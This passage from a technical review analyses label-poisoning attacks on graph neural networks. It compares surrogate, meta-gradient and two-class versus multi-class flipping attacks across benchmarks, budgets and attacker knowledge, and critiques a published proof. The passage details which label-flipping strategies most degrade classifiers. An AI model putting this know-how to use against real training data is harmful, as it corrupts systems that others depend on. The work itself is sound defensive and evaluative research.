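2. Select as many nodes as the budget allows, favouring those with high learned scores.
3. Give the selected nodes their new classes and all other nodes their true ones.
4. Train the GCN for 15 steps on these labels and measure the loss on the test nodes.
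5. Differentiate back through the training to update the probabilities and the scores.

The labels in step 3 are $H = \mathrm{diag}(b)\tilde{Y} + \mathrm{diag}(1-b)Y_l$, where $b$ has a 1 for each selected node and $\tilde{Y}$ holds the sampled classes. The forward pass uses these hard choices, and the backward pass replaces them with smooth scores and probabilities. The *fixed* version sets the new classes in advance, usually to each node's most likely wrong class according to a clean model, and learns only which nodes to flip.

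The attack handles test accuracy in the same way. For each test node $i$, the Gumbel-softmax loss adds random noise to the GCN's output for every class and picks the class with the highest result. It counts the correct picks in the forward pass and uses the smooth probabilities in the backward pass. The paper's formula adds the noise to the probability $p_{ic}$, which is probably a misprint, because the usual method adds it to $\ln p_{ic}$ so that it picks each class with exactly its predicted probability. With seven classes, the printed formula would pick a class only 31 percent of the time even if the GCN were certain of it.

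On Cora-ML, Lingam and colleagues compared the Gumbel-softmax loss with the cross-entropy and with the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. Averaged over five budgets, the GCN's accuracy was 67.0 percent with the Gumbel-softmax loss, 68.3 percent with the cross-entropy and 68.7 percent with the margin. These differences are smaller than the typical spread of two to three points across splits. At the 5 percent budget, the Gumbel-softmax loss gave the weakest attack.

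### Results under the faithful evaluation

Lingam and colleagues tested the attacks on GCN, GAT, APPNP and two models designed to resist wrong labels. On average, the linear surrogate attacks lowered accuracy more than the meta attacks, and the two-class versions lowered it more than the multi-class ones. The two-class SGC attack was the strongest overall. It lowered accuracy by up to 13 points more than earlier attacks, but on Cora-ML with a GCN it beat LafAK, the best of those, by at most about eight points. The attacker computes the SGC label flips once, without using the target model, and they transferred well to all five models.

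On Cora-ML at a 15 percent budget, the SGC attack and LafAK flipped labels between the same two classes, but the GCN confused test nodes from these classes more consistently after the SGC attack. This suggests that the SGC attack's advantage comes from which nodes' labels it flips, which fits the change from an approximate search to an exact one.

Bissessur and colleagues later ran two linear surrogate attacks against an undefended GCN on the same splits. The table shows the GCN's accuracy after each attack and, for comparison, after LafAK.

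| Graph | Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | LafAK | 80.1 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| Cora-ML | NTK, two-class | 76.8 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Cora-ML | SGC, multi-class | 75.9 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 35.6 |
| Citeseer | LafAK | 67.9 | 64.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 |
| Citeseer | NTK, two-class | 74.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| Citeseer | SGC, multi-class | 68.4 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 41.0 |
| Pubmed | LafAK | 72.1 | 67.9 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
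| Pubmed | NTK, two-class | 73.5 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Pubmed | SGC, multi-class | 74.8 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 49.9 |

The linear attacks were clearly stronger than LafAK on Cora-ML. On Citeseer and Pubmed, LafAK did more damage than either of them at the more realistic budgets of 5 and 10 percent, but the NTK attack overtook it at 20 percent. This experiment didn't include the two-class SGC attack, so it can't test the claim that this attack is the strongest. It does show that an exact solution for a linear surrogate doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

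The linear attacks don't require neighbours to share a class. In the Actor network, only 22 percent of edges join nodes of the same class, and a GCN with clean labels reached 29.4 percent accuracy on its five classes. The multi-class SGC attack lowered this to 10.8 percent with a 30 percent budget, below the 20 percent that uniform guessing would achieve.

### CoraFull and ogbn-arxiv

Lingam and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the new classes for the linear surrogate attack on CoraFull, a citation graph with 18,800 nodes and 70 classes. The first uses each node's most likely wrong class according to a clean model. The second ranks the classes by frequency, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and swaps labels within each pair. The third picks wrong classes at random, so the surrogate determines only which nodes are poisoned.

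| Budget | Linear, paired classes | Linear, likeliest wrong class | Linear, random class | Maximum gradient | Degree-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.96 | 56.14 | 57.41 | 56.19 | 55.70 | 57.01 |
| 10% | 50.22 | 51.27 | 54.49 | 52.15 | 54.02 | 55.21 |
| 15% | 43.99 | 46.31 | 51.67 | 47.58 | 52.86 | 54.74 |
| 20% | 38.10 | 41.47 | 48.30 | 43.02 | 51.53 | 53.56 |
| 30% | 27.92 | 33.29 | 40.93 | 31.71 | 48.56 | 51.29 |

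At a 5 percent budget, degree-based flipping did the most damage, but it beat the best linear attack by only 0.26 points, less than the spread of either, so the two are effectively tied. That budget is about 140 labels on this graph, or an average of two for each of the 70 classes, and so few wrong labels may do little harm whichever nodes the attacker chooses.

At 10 percent and above, the paired version was the strongest attack tested. At 30 percent, choosing the nodes with the surrogate lowered accuracy by 10.4 points compared with random flips, and pairing the classes lowered it by another 13.0. At 5 percent, choosing the nodes with the surrogate and the classes at random was no better than flipping at random.

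On ogbn-arxiv, the two-class SGC attack had the largest effect at two of the three budgets. LafAK didn't finish within the time limit.

| Budget | Two-class SGC | Label propagation attack | Maximum gradient | Degree-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.31 | 66.15 | 67.21 | 66.56 | 67.14 |
| 3% | 62.17 | 60.56 | 66.69 | 66.36 | 67.09 |
| 5% | 48.20 | 55.62 | 66.72 | 66.12 | 66.90 |

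The label propagation attack was stronger at 3 percent, so the paper's claim that the SGC attack outperforms existing attacks by a significant margin fits only the other two budgets. The paper gives no standard deviations for these results. The SGC attack's damage jumped by 14 points between 3 and 5 percent. This might happen if wrong labels began to outnumber correct ones in some regions of the graph, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

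Bissessur and colleagues found much less damage on this graph in their 2026 experiment. With a 5 percent budget, the multi-class SGC attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.9 to 68.0 percent, and the NTK attack lowered it to 70.0 percent. Splitting the graph probably weakened both attacks, since the surrogate for each subgraph ignores the influence of labels in the other subgraphs. The two experiments also used different GCNs and versions of the linear attack.

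### How the ranking changes between evaluations

The meta attack's rank depends heavily on the evaluation. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after the standard meta attack, the two-class SGC attack and LafAK. Within each evaluation, every attack faces the same kind of defender, so the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy does the most damage.

| Budget | Meta, default | SGC, default | LafAK, default | Meta, faithful | SGC, faithful | LafAK, faithful |
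|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.80 | 66.80 | 66.43 | 79.80 | 76.57 | 76.38 |
| 10% | 59.48 | 60.78 | 67.33 | 73.35 | 69.50 | 73.98 |
| 15% | 58.27 | 53.88 | 58.93 | 65.81 | 59.81 | 67.50 |
| 20% | 50.30 | 49.12 | 55.94 | 61.60 | 55.55 | 63.49 |

Under the default evaluation, the meta attack led by about five points at a 5 percent budget. At 10 percent, its lead of 1.3 points was within the spread, and at 15 and 20 percent the SGC attack was ahead. The meta attack's advantage in these figures is therefore clear only at the smallest budget, although Lingam and colleagues write that meta attacks significantly outperformed the others under this evaluation.

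Under the faithful evaluation, the meta attack became the weakest of the three attacks at a 5 percent budget, and the SGC attack beat it at every budget. Averaged over the four budgets, the GCN's accuracy was higher than under the default evaluation by 12.7 points for the meta attack and 7.7 points for the SGC attack. A researcher who tested only a 5 percent budget under the default evaluation would have concluded that attacking the real model works best, but the faithful evaluation supports the opposite conclusion.

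This is probably because the meta attack optimises labels against a GCN with fixed settings, and the defender then changes those settings by tuning. The SGC surrogate has no dropout, learning rate or stopping rule, so its flips can't depend on them.

### Surrogate attacks and adaptive attacks

These results seem to contradict what researchers had learned from attacks on edges. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested seven defences with adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the target model and its defensive measures. Researchers had usually computed an attack on an ordinary, untuned GCN and transferred it to the defended model. Measured robustness was 40 percent lower on average under adaptive attacks than under these transferred ones. They also transferred each adaptive attack to the other models, and the attack built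 for the target was the most effective in 15 of 16 cases. For poisoning, they recommend meta-gradients.

An exact solution is much harder to obtain for edges than for labels. Flipping a label changes $H$ and leaves $M$ fixed, so the effects of several flips on a linear surrogate add up. Changing an edge alters $\hat{A}$, which appears several times inside $M$, including in the inverse, so the effects of several changes interact even in the linear surrogate. The attacker therefore has to use an approximate search, whichever model the attack uses. The search space is also much larger. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes that an attacker could connect or disconnect, but only 1,680 ways to change one of the 280 labels.

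Meta-gradients may also be better suited to attacking edges than labels, because a false edge does part of its damage directly while a false label acts only through training. 15 steps cover little of a training run that can last 1,000 rounds.

For the same reason, the meta attack only approximates an attack on the real model. The model it uses has the same architecture as the defender's but gets much less training, with no early stopping and none of the defender's tuning. The choice of model is also separate from the use of meta-gradients. Zügner and Günnemann's original meta-gradient attack on edges used a linearised GCN as its surrogate because they assumed the attacker didn't know the target model.

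The meta attack's results also suggest that its search is poor. Lingam and colleagues tried an *expanded* version with a separate score for every combination of a training node and a wrong class. It can represent the same sets of flips as the standard version, so a perfect search would give both the same result. With a 30 percent budget on Cora-ML, the expanded version left a GCN at 71.7 percent accuracy, while the standard version left it at 54.5 percent. This 17-point gap is larger than any difference between the SGC attack and LafAK on that graph.

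They didn't tune the number of training steps or the learning rates because they lacked the computing power, and wrote that doing so could make the meta attacks stronger. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that such details matter for attacks on edges. For example, a meta-gradient attack could be strengthened by replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent or by starting from the result of another attack. Other weaknesses are specific to edges, such as the bias of meta-gradient attacks towards edges near the training nodes, which *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) addresses. This bias can't arise with labels because every candidate is a training node.

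The comparison therefore shows only that an exact attack on a rough model beat a short, untuned search on a better one. It doesn't establish that knowledge of the target model is useless for label poisoning. A more informative test would start the meta attack from the SGC attack's flips, train the inner GCN for longer with several settings, and keep the most damaging labels found. If the attacker judged every candidate set of labels by fully training and tuning a GCN, the result would be at least as strong as the SGC attack by that measure, and any improvement would show how much damage the SGC attack had missed by relying on a linear surrogate.

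## Why flips between two classes can do more damage

In the faithful evaluation by Lingam and colleagues, attacks restricted to swapping labels between two classes did more damage on average than their multi-class versions. This is unexpected because an attacker who may use all seven classes of Cora-ML can copy any two-class attack, so the restriction should never make an attack stronger. For the linear surrogate attacks, sorting finds the best flips for the surrogate's objective with or without the restriction, so a poor search can't be the reason, and the multi-class attack is always at least as strong on that objective. It must lose its advantage when the flips chosen using the surrogate are applied to the defender's GCN.

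Random and degree-based flipping also became stronger when Lingam and colleagues restricted them to two classes. These methods use no surrogate, so at least part of the effect must have another cause.

### Random flips and the majority of labels

Suppose many labelled papers have similar features and the same true topic. An attacker flips a share $e$ of their labels and spreads the flips evenly over $s$ wrong classes. The true class keeps a share $1-e$ and each wrong class gets $e/s$, so the true class stays the most common as long as

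$$1 - e > \frac{e}{s}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

With one wrong class, the limit is one half. With six, it is six sevenths.

The budgets in most experiments stop at 30 percent, well below either limit. But a two-class attack uses its whole budget on two classes. In a balanced split of Cora-ML, these classes have 40 of the 140 training labels, so 20 flips (a budget of 14 percent) make half of the 40 wrong. On Pubmed, where two classes have 40 of the 60 labels, the same 20 flips require a budget of 33 percent. The labels of all other classes stay correct, which limits the total damage.

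Concentrated flips can also do harm below the limit when labels are scarce. Suppose a model predicts the most common of five nearby labels, breaking ties at random, and the attacker flips each label with 30 percent probability. If every flip goes to the same wrong class, the prediction is wrong 16 percent of the time. If each flip goes to one of six wrong classes at random, the prediction is wrong only 6 percent of the time.

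Experiments on accidental label noise show a similar pattern. *NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of random flips in both the training and validation labels. Pair noise moves all of a class's flipped labels to one partner class, while uniform noise can move them to any wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora, averaged over ten runs. Its accuracy with clean labels was 80.7 percent.

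| Share of labels flipped | Pair noise | Uniform noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.4 | 78.6 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 73.1 | 75.9 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 65.4 | 71.1 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 54.0 | 67.9 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 44.2 | 54.4 | 10.3 |

At noise rates up to 30 percent, the differences between the two kinds of noise are about as large as the spread between runs, so the two clearly differ only at 40 and 50 percent. The limits also predict the size of the damage poorly. With 50 percent uniform noise, the true class still has about six times as many labels as any wrong class, but the GCN lost 26 points.

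Wang and colleagues suggest that flips to many classes push a model's weights in different directions and partly cancel out, while flips to one class push them in the same direction. To test this, they measured how often a GCN reproduced the wrong labels when half of its training labels were wrong. On BlogCatalog, a dense social network, it reproduced 72 percent of them with pair noise and 33 percent with uniform noise. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it reproduced over 90 percent with either kind of noise, so cancellation during training explains little on these two sparse graphs. Even if a model memorises every wrong label, flips to a single class may still affect its predictions for other nodes more than flips to many classes do.

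### Proposition 3

Lingam and colleagues formalized the argument about random flips. In their third proposition, the attacker keeps each label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise changes it to one of $s$ permitted wrong classes, each equally likely. They consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class and is as accurate as any model could be with unlimited data. They claim that if this classifier learns from the flipped labels, its accuracy on the true labels is lowest when only one wrong class is permitted ($s = 1$).

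The proof uses an approximate formula from Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*:

$$\mathrm{acc}(s) \approx \frac{m}{1 + \exp\!\big(\tfrac{s+1}{s}(2m-1)(\epsilon - \tfrac{s}{s+1})\big)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average probability of the true class when all labels are clean. At $\epsilon = s/(s+1)$, the exponent is zero and the accuracy is half of $m$, so this tipping point matches the limit from counting labels. Multiplying out the exponent gives

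$$(2m-1)\Big(\epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{s} - 1\Big).$$

The number of wrong classes, $s$, appears only in $\epsilon/s$. If $m$ is above one half, a larger $s$ makes the exponent smaller and the accuracy higher, so accuracy is lowest at $s = 1$. If $m$ is below one half, the formula predicts that a larger $s$ lowers accuracy.

The published proof is presented as covering lower values of $m$ as well, but it works only for $m$ above one half. Its step from $m > 1/s$ to $2m > 1$ is invalid when $s$ is 3 or more. With $s = 6$ and $m = 0.4$, for example, $m$ is above $1/s$ but $2m$ is only 0.8. The case $m \le 1/s$ is then dismissed as no better than chance, with a citation to Oyen and colleagues, but their remark concerns $1/c$, where $c$ is the total number of classes. With seven classes and $s = 2$, a true-class probability of 0.4 is below $1/s$ but nearly three times chance.

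The proposition may still hold for lower values, but it would need a different proof there, because the formula assumes that a single rival class holds all the remaining probability. If the true class has a probability of 0.4 and six other classes have 0.1 each, the true class leads by 0.3, but the formula gives a margin of −0.2.

On the three citation graphs, the condition holds at least on average. If the best possible classifier has accuracy $a$, the average probability of the true class is at least $a^2$. A GCN with clean labels reached 82.7 percent on Cora-ML and 74.1 percent on Citeseer, so $m$ is on average at least 0.68 and 0.55, respectively. But the proposition applies to each class separately, and $m$ could fall below one half for a class that is hard to recognise.

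Even where the proposition holds, it gives only the direction of the effect. The formula replaces the choice of the most probable class with a smooth curve. The version that Lingam and colleagues use is too flat to estimate accuracy. For $m = 0.9$, it gives an accuracy of 62 percent even without flips. Oyen and colleagues plot a much steeper version, which gives about 90 percent at $\epsilon = 0.3$ for both $s = 1$ and $s = 6$. Under this steeper version, the number of wrong classes would make almost no difference at the usual budgets if labels were unlimited.

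Their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, fit this. They trained models with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images to reduce the effect of wrong labels. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 90.6 percent for one wrong class and 90.7 percent for five. At 40 percent, the figures were 77.8 and 85.0 percent, and at 60 percent, they were 12.3 and 76.0 percent. The differences at smaller budgets on Cora are therefore probably due to its small number of labels.

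### An exact result for uniform flips

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a related result that doesn't require $m$ to be above one half. If random flips are spread evenly over all wrong classes and affect less than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels, where $K$ is the number of classes, the Bayes optimal classifier stays the same for any data. No other pattern of random flips guarantees this. With unlimited labels, uniform flips on seven classes would do no harm at any budget below about 86 percent, so flips between two classes would do at least as much harm.

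A small example shows how flips between two classes can do more damage than flips spread over all classes. Suppose that among papers with similar features, 55 percent belong to class A and 45 percent to class C. An attacker swaps 20 percent of the labels between classes A and B and leaves class C alone. The labels are now 44 percent A, 11 percent B and 45 percent C, so a model that learns them well will predict C. If the attacker instead flips 20 percent of all labels evenly over seven classes, which takes nearly twice as many flips in this group, A still leads C by 45.5 to 37.8 percent, and the model would still predict A.

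The example also differs from the setting of Proposition 3. With $s = 1$, the proposition allows flips from every class to its own partner class, as in pair noise, while the two-class attacks leave most classes untouched. Lingam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is slightly more general than their attacks. The proposition therefore supports concentrating the flips from each class on one target class, but it doesn't show that an attacker should flip labels in only two classes.

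### The surrogate gap

Lingam and colleagues rightly limit the proposition to random flips. Oyen and colleagues show that the most harmful flips depend on each item's features, so results about flips that ignore features understate what an attacker can do.

Concentrating flips on one rival class helps an optimised attack on a single prediction. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, moving a label from the true class to its rival reduces the true class's lead by twice the label's weight, while moving it to any other class reduces the lead by just the label's weight. But a multi-class attacker can also choose the rival, so this doesn't explain why restricting the attacker to two classes would help.

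Lingam and colleagues give one explanation, which is that the surrogate minimises a squared loss while the defender minimises the cross-entropy. They trained models with each loss on the same poisoned labels from Cora-ML and compared the accuracies. The table's two middle columns give the change in accuracy from switching to the cross-entropy, where a positive number means the attack lost some of its effect. The last two columns give the accuracy of an untuned GCN under the SGC attacks.

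| Budget | Change, two-class | Change, multi-class | Untuned GCN, two-class | Untuned GCN, multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | +1.79 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| 10% | +1.55 | +3.76 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| 15% | +0.69 | +6.01 | 65.5 | 59.1 |
| 20% | −0.82 | +8.36 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 30% | −2.18 | +9.88 | 45.8 | 47.8 |

The multi-class attack lost up to 9.88 points of its effect, and the drop grew with the budget, while the two-class attack lost at most 1.55 points and gained some at the larger budgets. This is good evidence that the multi-class attack relies more on details of the squared loss than the two-class attack does.

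It doesn't fully explain the reversal, because an attack can lose several points and still be the stronger one. The untuned GCN presumably also used cross-entropy, as the defender's models normally do, yet the multi-class attack did more damage to it at every budget up to 20 percent. The multi-class attack led by three to six points at budgets of 10 to 20 percent. At 30 percent, the two-class attack led by two points, which is less than its spread across splits.

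### Overfitting to untuned models

The other explanation is that multi-class attacks overfit to a model with default settings. After tuning, the two-class variants were stronger on average. Lingam and colleagues compare the two-class restriction to regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. A two-class attacker has only one possible flip for each label in the two chosen classes, and so has fewer ways than a multi-class attacker to exploit the peculiarities of one model.

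This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The order of the attacks changed when the defender tuned the model, and overfitting is one possible reason. A direct test would measure both attacks against many models with different settings and check whether the damage from the multi-class attack varies more.

The attack's objective may also be part of the reason, although Lingam and colleagues don't test this. The linear surrogate attack minimises a total score that doesn't depend on which wrong class gains, so the new class it picks for a label may not be the strongest rival of the true one. If neighbouring labels change to different classes, the wrong classes may each gain too little to overtake the true one. In a two-class attack, all the support that one class loses goes to the same rival.

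### Undefended models in the 2026 study

More recently, Bissessur and colleagues tested a new defence, and an undefended GCN for comparison, against the two-class NTK attack and the multi-class SGC attack. The table shows how many more points the GCN's accuracy fell under the multi-class attack than under the two-class one. A negative number means that the two-class attack did more damage.

| Graph | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
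|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | +0.8 | −2.0 | +4.5 | +10.7 |
| Citeseer | +5.6 | −0.2 | −24.9 | −7.8 |
| Pubmed | −1.4 | −4.9 | −12.0 | −14.7 |
| Amazon Photo (products) | +1.0 | +1.1 | −8.0 | no result |
| Amazon-ratings (products) | +2.2 | +4.8 | +12.9 | +15.5 |
| Computer science co-authors | +5.7 | +8.3 | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Physics co-authors | +15.0 | +6.7 | +5.9 | +3.7 |

With a 30 percent budget, the multi-class attack was stronger on Cora-ML but weaker on Citeseer and Pubmed. Across the seven graphs, it did more damage in 17 of 27 comparisons. Some of the differences are small compared with the spread over five runs. On Pubmed with a 20 percent budget, for instance, the multi-class attack had a standard deviation of 12 points.

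The two attacks differ in their surrogates as well as in the class restriction, and either difference could determine which attack is stronger on a given graph. Separating the two effects would require testing the missing combinations, a two-class SGC attack and a multi-class NTK attack. In these results, neither attack is stronger on every graph, even at the same budget.

LafAK is a somewhat closer comparison, since it swaps labels between two classes and uses nearly the same linear surrogate as the SGC attack. In the same experiments, the multi-class SGC attack did more damage than LafAK at every budget on Cora-ML. LafAK did more at every budget on Citeseer and Pubmed, though most of these leads were within the spread. LafAK only approximates the best flips for its surrogate, which should put it at a disadvantage. The restriction to two classes may have made up for this, but so may LafAK's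 objective, which approximates the number of errors more directly.

The two studies both tested attacks with the SGC surrogate on the same Cora-ML splits. The two-class attack from 2024 reduced a tuned GCN's accuracy to 55.6 percent with a 20 percent budget and 47.5 percent with a 30 percent budget. The multi-class attack from 2026 reduced it to 49.3 and 35.6 percent. LafAK's results differ between the studies by only about two points at the 20 percent budget and one point at the 30 percent budget, so different implementations probably don't explain the whole gap. This suggests that the multi-class SGC attack can be stronger at large budgets on Cora-ML.

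That would contradict the 2024 ranking, except that Lingam and colleagues retuned the model for each poisoned set of labels, while Bissessur and colleagues kept the chosen settings fixed. A multi-class attack that overfits to particular settings should do better against a model with fixed settings, so the explanation from 2024 could account for both results.

At budgets of 40 and 50 percent, the order on Cora-ML changed again. The NTK attack reduced accuracy to 23.0 and 14.1 percent, and the multi-class attack reduced it to 33.1 and 27.6 percent. Swaps between only two classes could hardly reduce accuracy to 14 percent, because the labels of the other five classes would still be correct. The NTK attack had probably run out of labels to flip in its first two classes and moved on to others, so these budgets are a poor test of limiting flips to two classes.

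### Matching the permitted classes

Changing which classes an attack may flip labels between can alter its measured strength by several points, as much as many reported differences between attacks. Comparing a two-class attack with a multi-class one therefore doesn't show which is better at choosing nodes. For that, both attacks and the random and degree-based baselines need to use the same classes. Lingam and colleagues did this in their main comparison, where the baselines also swapped labels between two classes.

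On ogbn-arxiv, the random flips seem to have used all 40 classes, while the SGC attack used only two. Some of the attack's 18.7-point lead over random flips at a 5 percent budget may therefore come from concentrating about 4,500 flips on two classes. Comparing the attack with random swaps between the same two classes would show how much its choice of nodes contributed.

Attacks can also differ in which classes lose labels and which gain them. The maximum gradient attack takes labels from any class but moves them all into one. On CoraFull, the strongest linear attack used all 70 classes but gave each a fixed partner class, so it concentrated its targets as a two-class attack does without being limited to two classes. Each of these attacks needs its own random baseline that moves labels between the same classes.

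An unrestricted attacker can compute both the two-class and the multi-class labels, train a model on each, and use whichever set does more damage. The restriction is therefore not a fairness issue when the aim is to measure what such an attacker can do.

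## Budget, attacker knowledge and statistical spread

A comparison of two attacks can be unfair even when both face the same defender and have the same permitted classes. One attacker may change twice as many labels as the other, or know the graph's edges when the other doesn't. Even when the attackers have the same budget and knowledge, one attack may leave a lower average accuracy only by chance, because of how the data was split.

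### What a percentage is a share of

A 10 percent budget on Cora-ML can mean 14 labels or 28, depending on whether it is a share of the 140 training labels or of all 280 labels that the attacker can change under the faithful evaluation. Lingam and colleagues take it to mean 14 training labels, while Bissessur and colleagues count 28 poisoned nodes in an illustration of a 10 percent attack on the same splits.

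The two numbers probably describe the same budget. The 2024 paper gives 14 as the number of wrong training labels "in expectation", which makes sense only if that number is random. It is random if the attacker changes 28 labels before the defender splits the pool.

A separate measurement in the 2024 paper supports this reading. The two-class SGC attack with a 30 percent budget lowered the share of Cora-ML's edges that join nodes of the same class from 82 to 77 percent. With a pool of 280 labels, this budget covers 84 nodes, or 3 percent of the graph. These nodes touch about 6 percent of the edges, so relabelling them should lower the share by about five points, matching the measured drop. With a pool of 140, the attack would relabel only 42 nodes and should lower the share by about 2.4 points. On Citeseer, the same estimate gives 5.5 points for a pool of 240 labels and 2.7 for 120, and the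 measured drop was six. The estimate assumes that the poisoned nodes have an average number of neighbours, so it strongly suggests this reading but does not prove it.

Under the older default evaluation, the attacker could change only training labels, and a 10 percent budget meant exactly 14 label flips. Under the corrected evaluation, 10 percent means 28 flips, about 14 of which are in the training set.

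Mistaking one denominator for the other can affect the measured accuracy more than the choice of attack does. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 percent lowered a tuned GCN's accuracy under the two-class SGC attack by 14 points, while that attack's largest lead over LafAK was about eight points.

Gosch and colleagues state the budget as a number of labels, which avoids the ambiguity, but readers still need to know the size of the label set. Ten flips are 7 percent of 140 labels, but about 1 percent of the 840 to 1,120 labels they train their own models on. Percentages also don't show how much work an attack takes. Five percent of the Cora-ML pool is 14 labels, which a single dishonest crowd worker could submit, while five percent of the training labels in ogbn-arxiv is 4,547.

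An attack may also change fewer labels than its budget allows. The linear surrogate attack stops when no remaining flip would lower the surrogate's score. The standard meta attack samples new classes from a distribution that seems to include the true class, so it may use part of its budget on labels that stay the same. It is safest to report how many labels the attack changed.

### What the attacker knows

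Lingam and colleagues define three attackers, all of whom know every node's features. Varun and colleagues use a fourth attacker, who knows the labels but not the features, against privacy-preserving GNNs.

| Attacker | Features | Edges | Training labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Known | Known | True | True |
| Predicted test labels | Known | Known | True | Predicted |
| No edges | Known | Unknown | True | True |
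| No features | Unknown | Known, at least for node degrees | True | True |

These four attackers can't be ranked from strongest to weakest, because the one without edges still has the true test labels, which the one with predicted labels lacks. Each of the four has the edges, the true test labels or both, but many real attackers would probably have neither.

Common names for threat models are a poor substitute for such a list. Varun and colleagues call their attacker white-box. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reserves that term for attackers who know the model's parameters and the labels. It uses "gray-box" for attackers who have the training data and labels and can train a surrogate on them. The attacker of Varun and colleagues needs features even to compute the SGC surrogate.

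Access to the GNN's parameters also does little to distinguish label poisoning attacks, because the attacker acts before the defender trains, when the final parameters don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues present not needing the parameters as an advantage of the maximum gradient attack, but LafAK and the linear surrogate attack don't need them either. Specifying whether the attacker knows the defender's architecture and settings is more useful.

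In experiments by Lingam and colleagues on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, the two-class SGC attack did almost the same damage whether it used true or predicted test labels. With predicted labels, the two-class SGC attack and the meta attack still beat the earlier attacks that used true labels.

A likely explanation is that the surrogate's objective ranks flips by each training node's total influence on all test nodes of a class. If a clean model correctly predicts the classes of about 80 percent of the test nodes, most terms in each total stay the same, and so does most of the ranking. This might not hold on a graph such as Actor, where even a GCN trained on clean labels misclassifies most nodes.

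### An attack without the edges

Knowing the edges matters more to the attacker. Lingam and colleagues gave the attacker only Cora-ML's features and built a substitute graph that links each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar features. They computed the attacks on this nearest-neighbour graph and tested the poisoned labels on a GCN under the faithful evaluation. The table gives the GCN's accuracy.

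| Budget | SGC, with edges | SGC, without edges | LafAK, with edges | LafAK, without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.57 | 77.99 | 76.38 | 77.49 |
| 10% | 69.50 | 74.83 | 73.98 | 75.56 |
| 15% | 59.81 | 67.77 | 67.50 | 69.47 |
| 20% | 55.55 | 63.17 | 63.49 | 65.54 |
| 30% | 47.47 | 50.43 | 52.80 | 53.93 |
| Average | 61.78 | 66.84 | 66.83 | 68.40 |

The two-class SGC attack did as much damage on average without using the graph's edges as LafAK did using them. The paper fairly presents this as a strength, because a less informed attacker matched the best earlier attack.

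In the same results, the SGC attack's average lead over LafAK was 5.1 points when both attackers knew the edges and 1.6 points when neither did. At a 5 percent budget without edges, LafAK did slightly more damage. An exact solution may help less when the matrix it solves for describes the defender's model poorly. Comparing the SGC attack with edges to LafAK without them would give a lead of 6.6 points, and a reader could easily credit all of it to the better optimisation.

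The experiment covers one graph, and the attacker still knew the true test labels. It therefore isolates how much knowing the edges helps the attacker, and provides little evidence about an outsider who knows neither the edges nor the test labels.

### Why accuracy changes with the split

When 140 of 2,810 papers have labels, accuracy depends on which 140 they are. A sample may cover every part of the graph or miss a whole group of similar papers.

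In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) measured this spread with clean labels, training each model on 100 random splits with 20 sets of starting weights per split. A GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points on Cora and 2.9 on Pubmed. They also compared models on the standard split and one other random split of the same size. On Cora, GAT led the GCN by 82.8 to 81.9 percent on the standard split, but the GCN led by 79.0 to 77.9 percent on the other. Changing the split alone lowered the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed from 79.0 to 69.5 percent.

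Poisoning adds another source of variation, because the number of false labels in the training set also depends on the split. If the pool contains 28 false labels, the training set will usually contain between 9 and 19 of them, so a nominal 10 percent attack usually poisons 6 to 14 percent of the training labels.

The earlier attack papers didn't report the spread across splits, so readers couldn't tell whether one attack had beaten another by chance. Lingam and colleagues later measured that spread under the default evaluation. With a 20 percent budget on Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy averaged 58.7 percent under the maximum gradient attack, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 55.9 percent under LafAK, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the results are roughly normal and independent, a researcher who tried both attacks on one random split would find the maximum gradient attack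 stronger about 36 percent of the time, even though it is weaker on average.

### Testing a difference over ten splits

A standard deviation describes how much single results vary. A comparison of averages needs the standard error of their difference, which shrinks as the number of splits $n$ grows:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two attacks. At a 5 percent budget, they are 1.89 for the two-class SGC attack and 2.10 for LafAK. With ten splits, the standard error is 0.89 points, and the difference between the averages is only 0.19. At 15 percent, the standard error is 1.13 and the difference is 7.69, nearly seven times the standard error.

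With ten splits per attack, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on each side of the difference. The table applies this to a tuned GCN on Cora-ML. A positive lead means the SGC attack did more damage.

| Budget | SGC | LafAK | SGC's lead | 95% interval |
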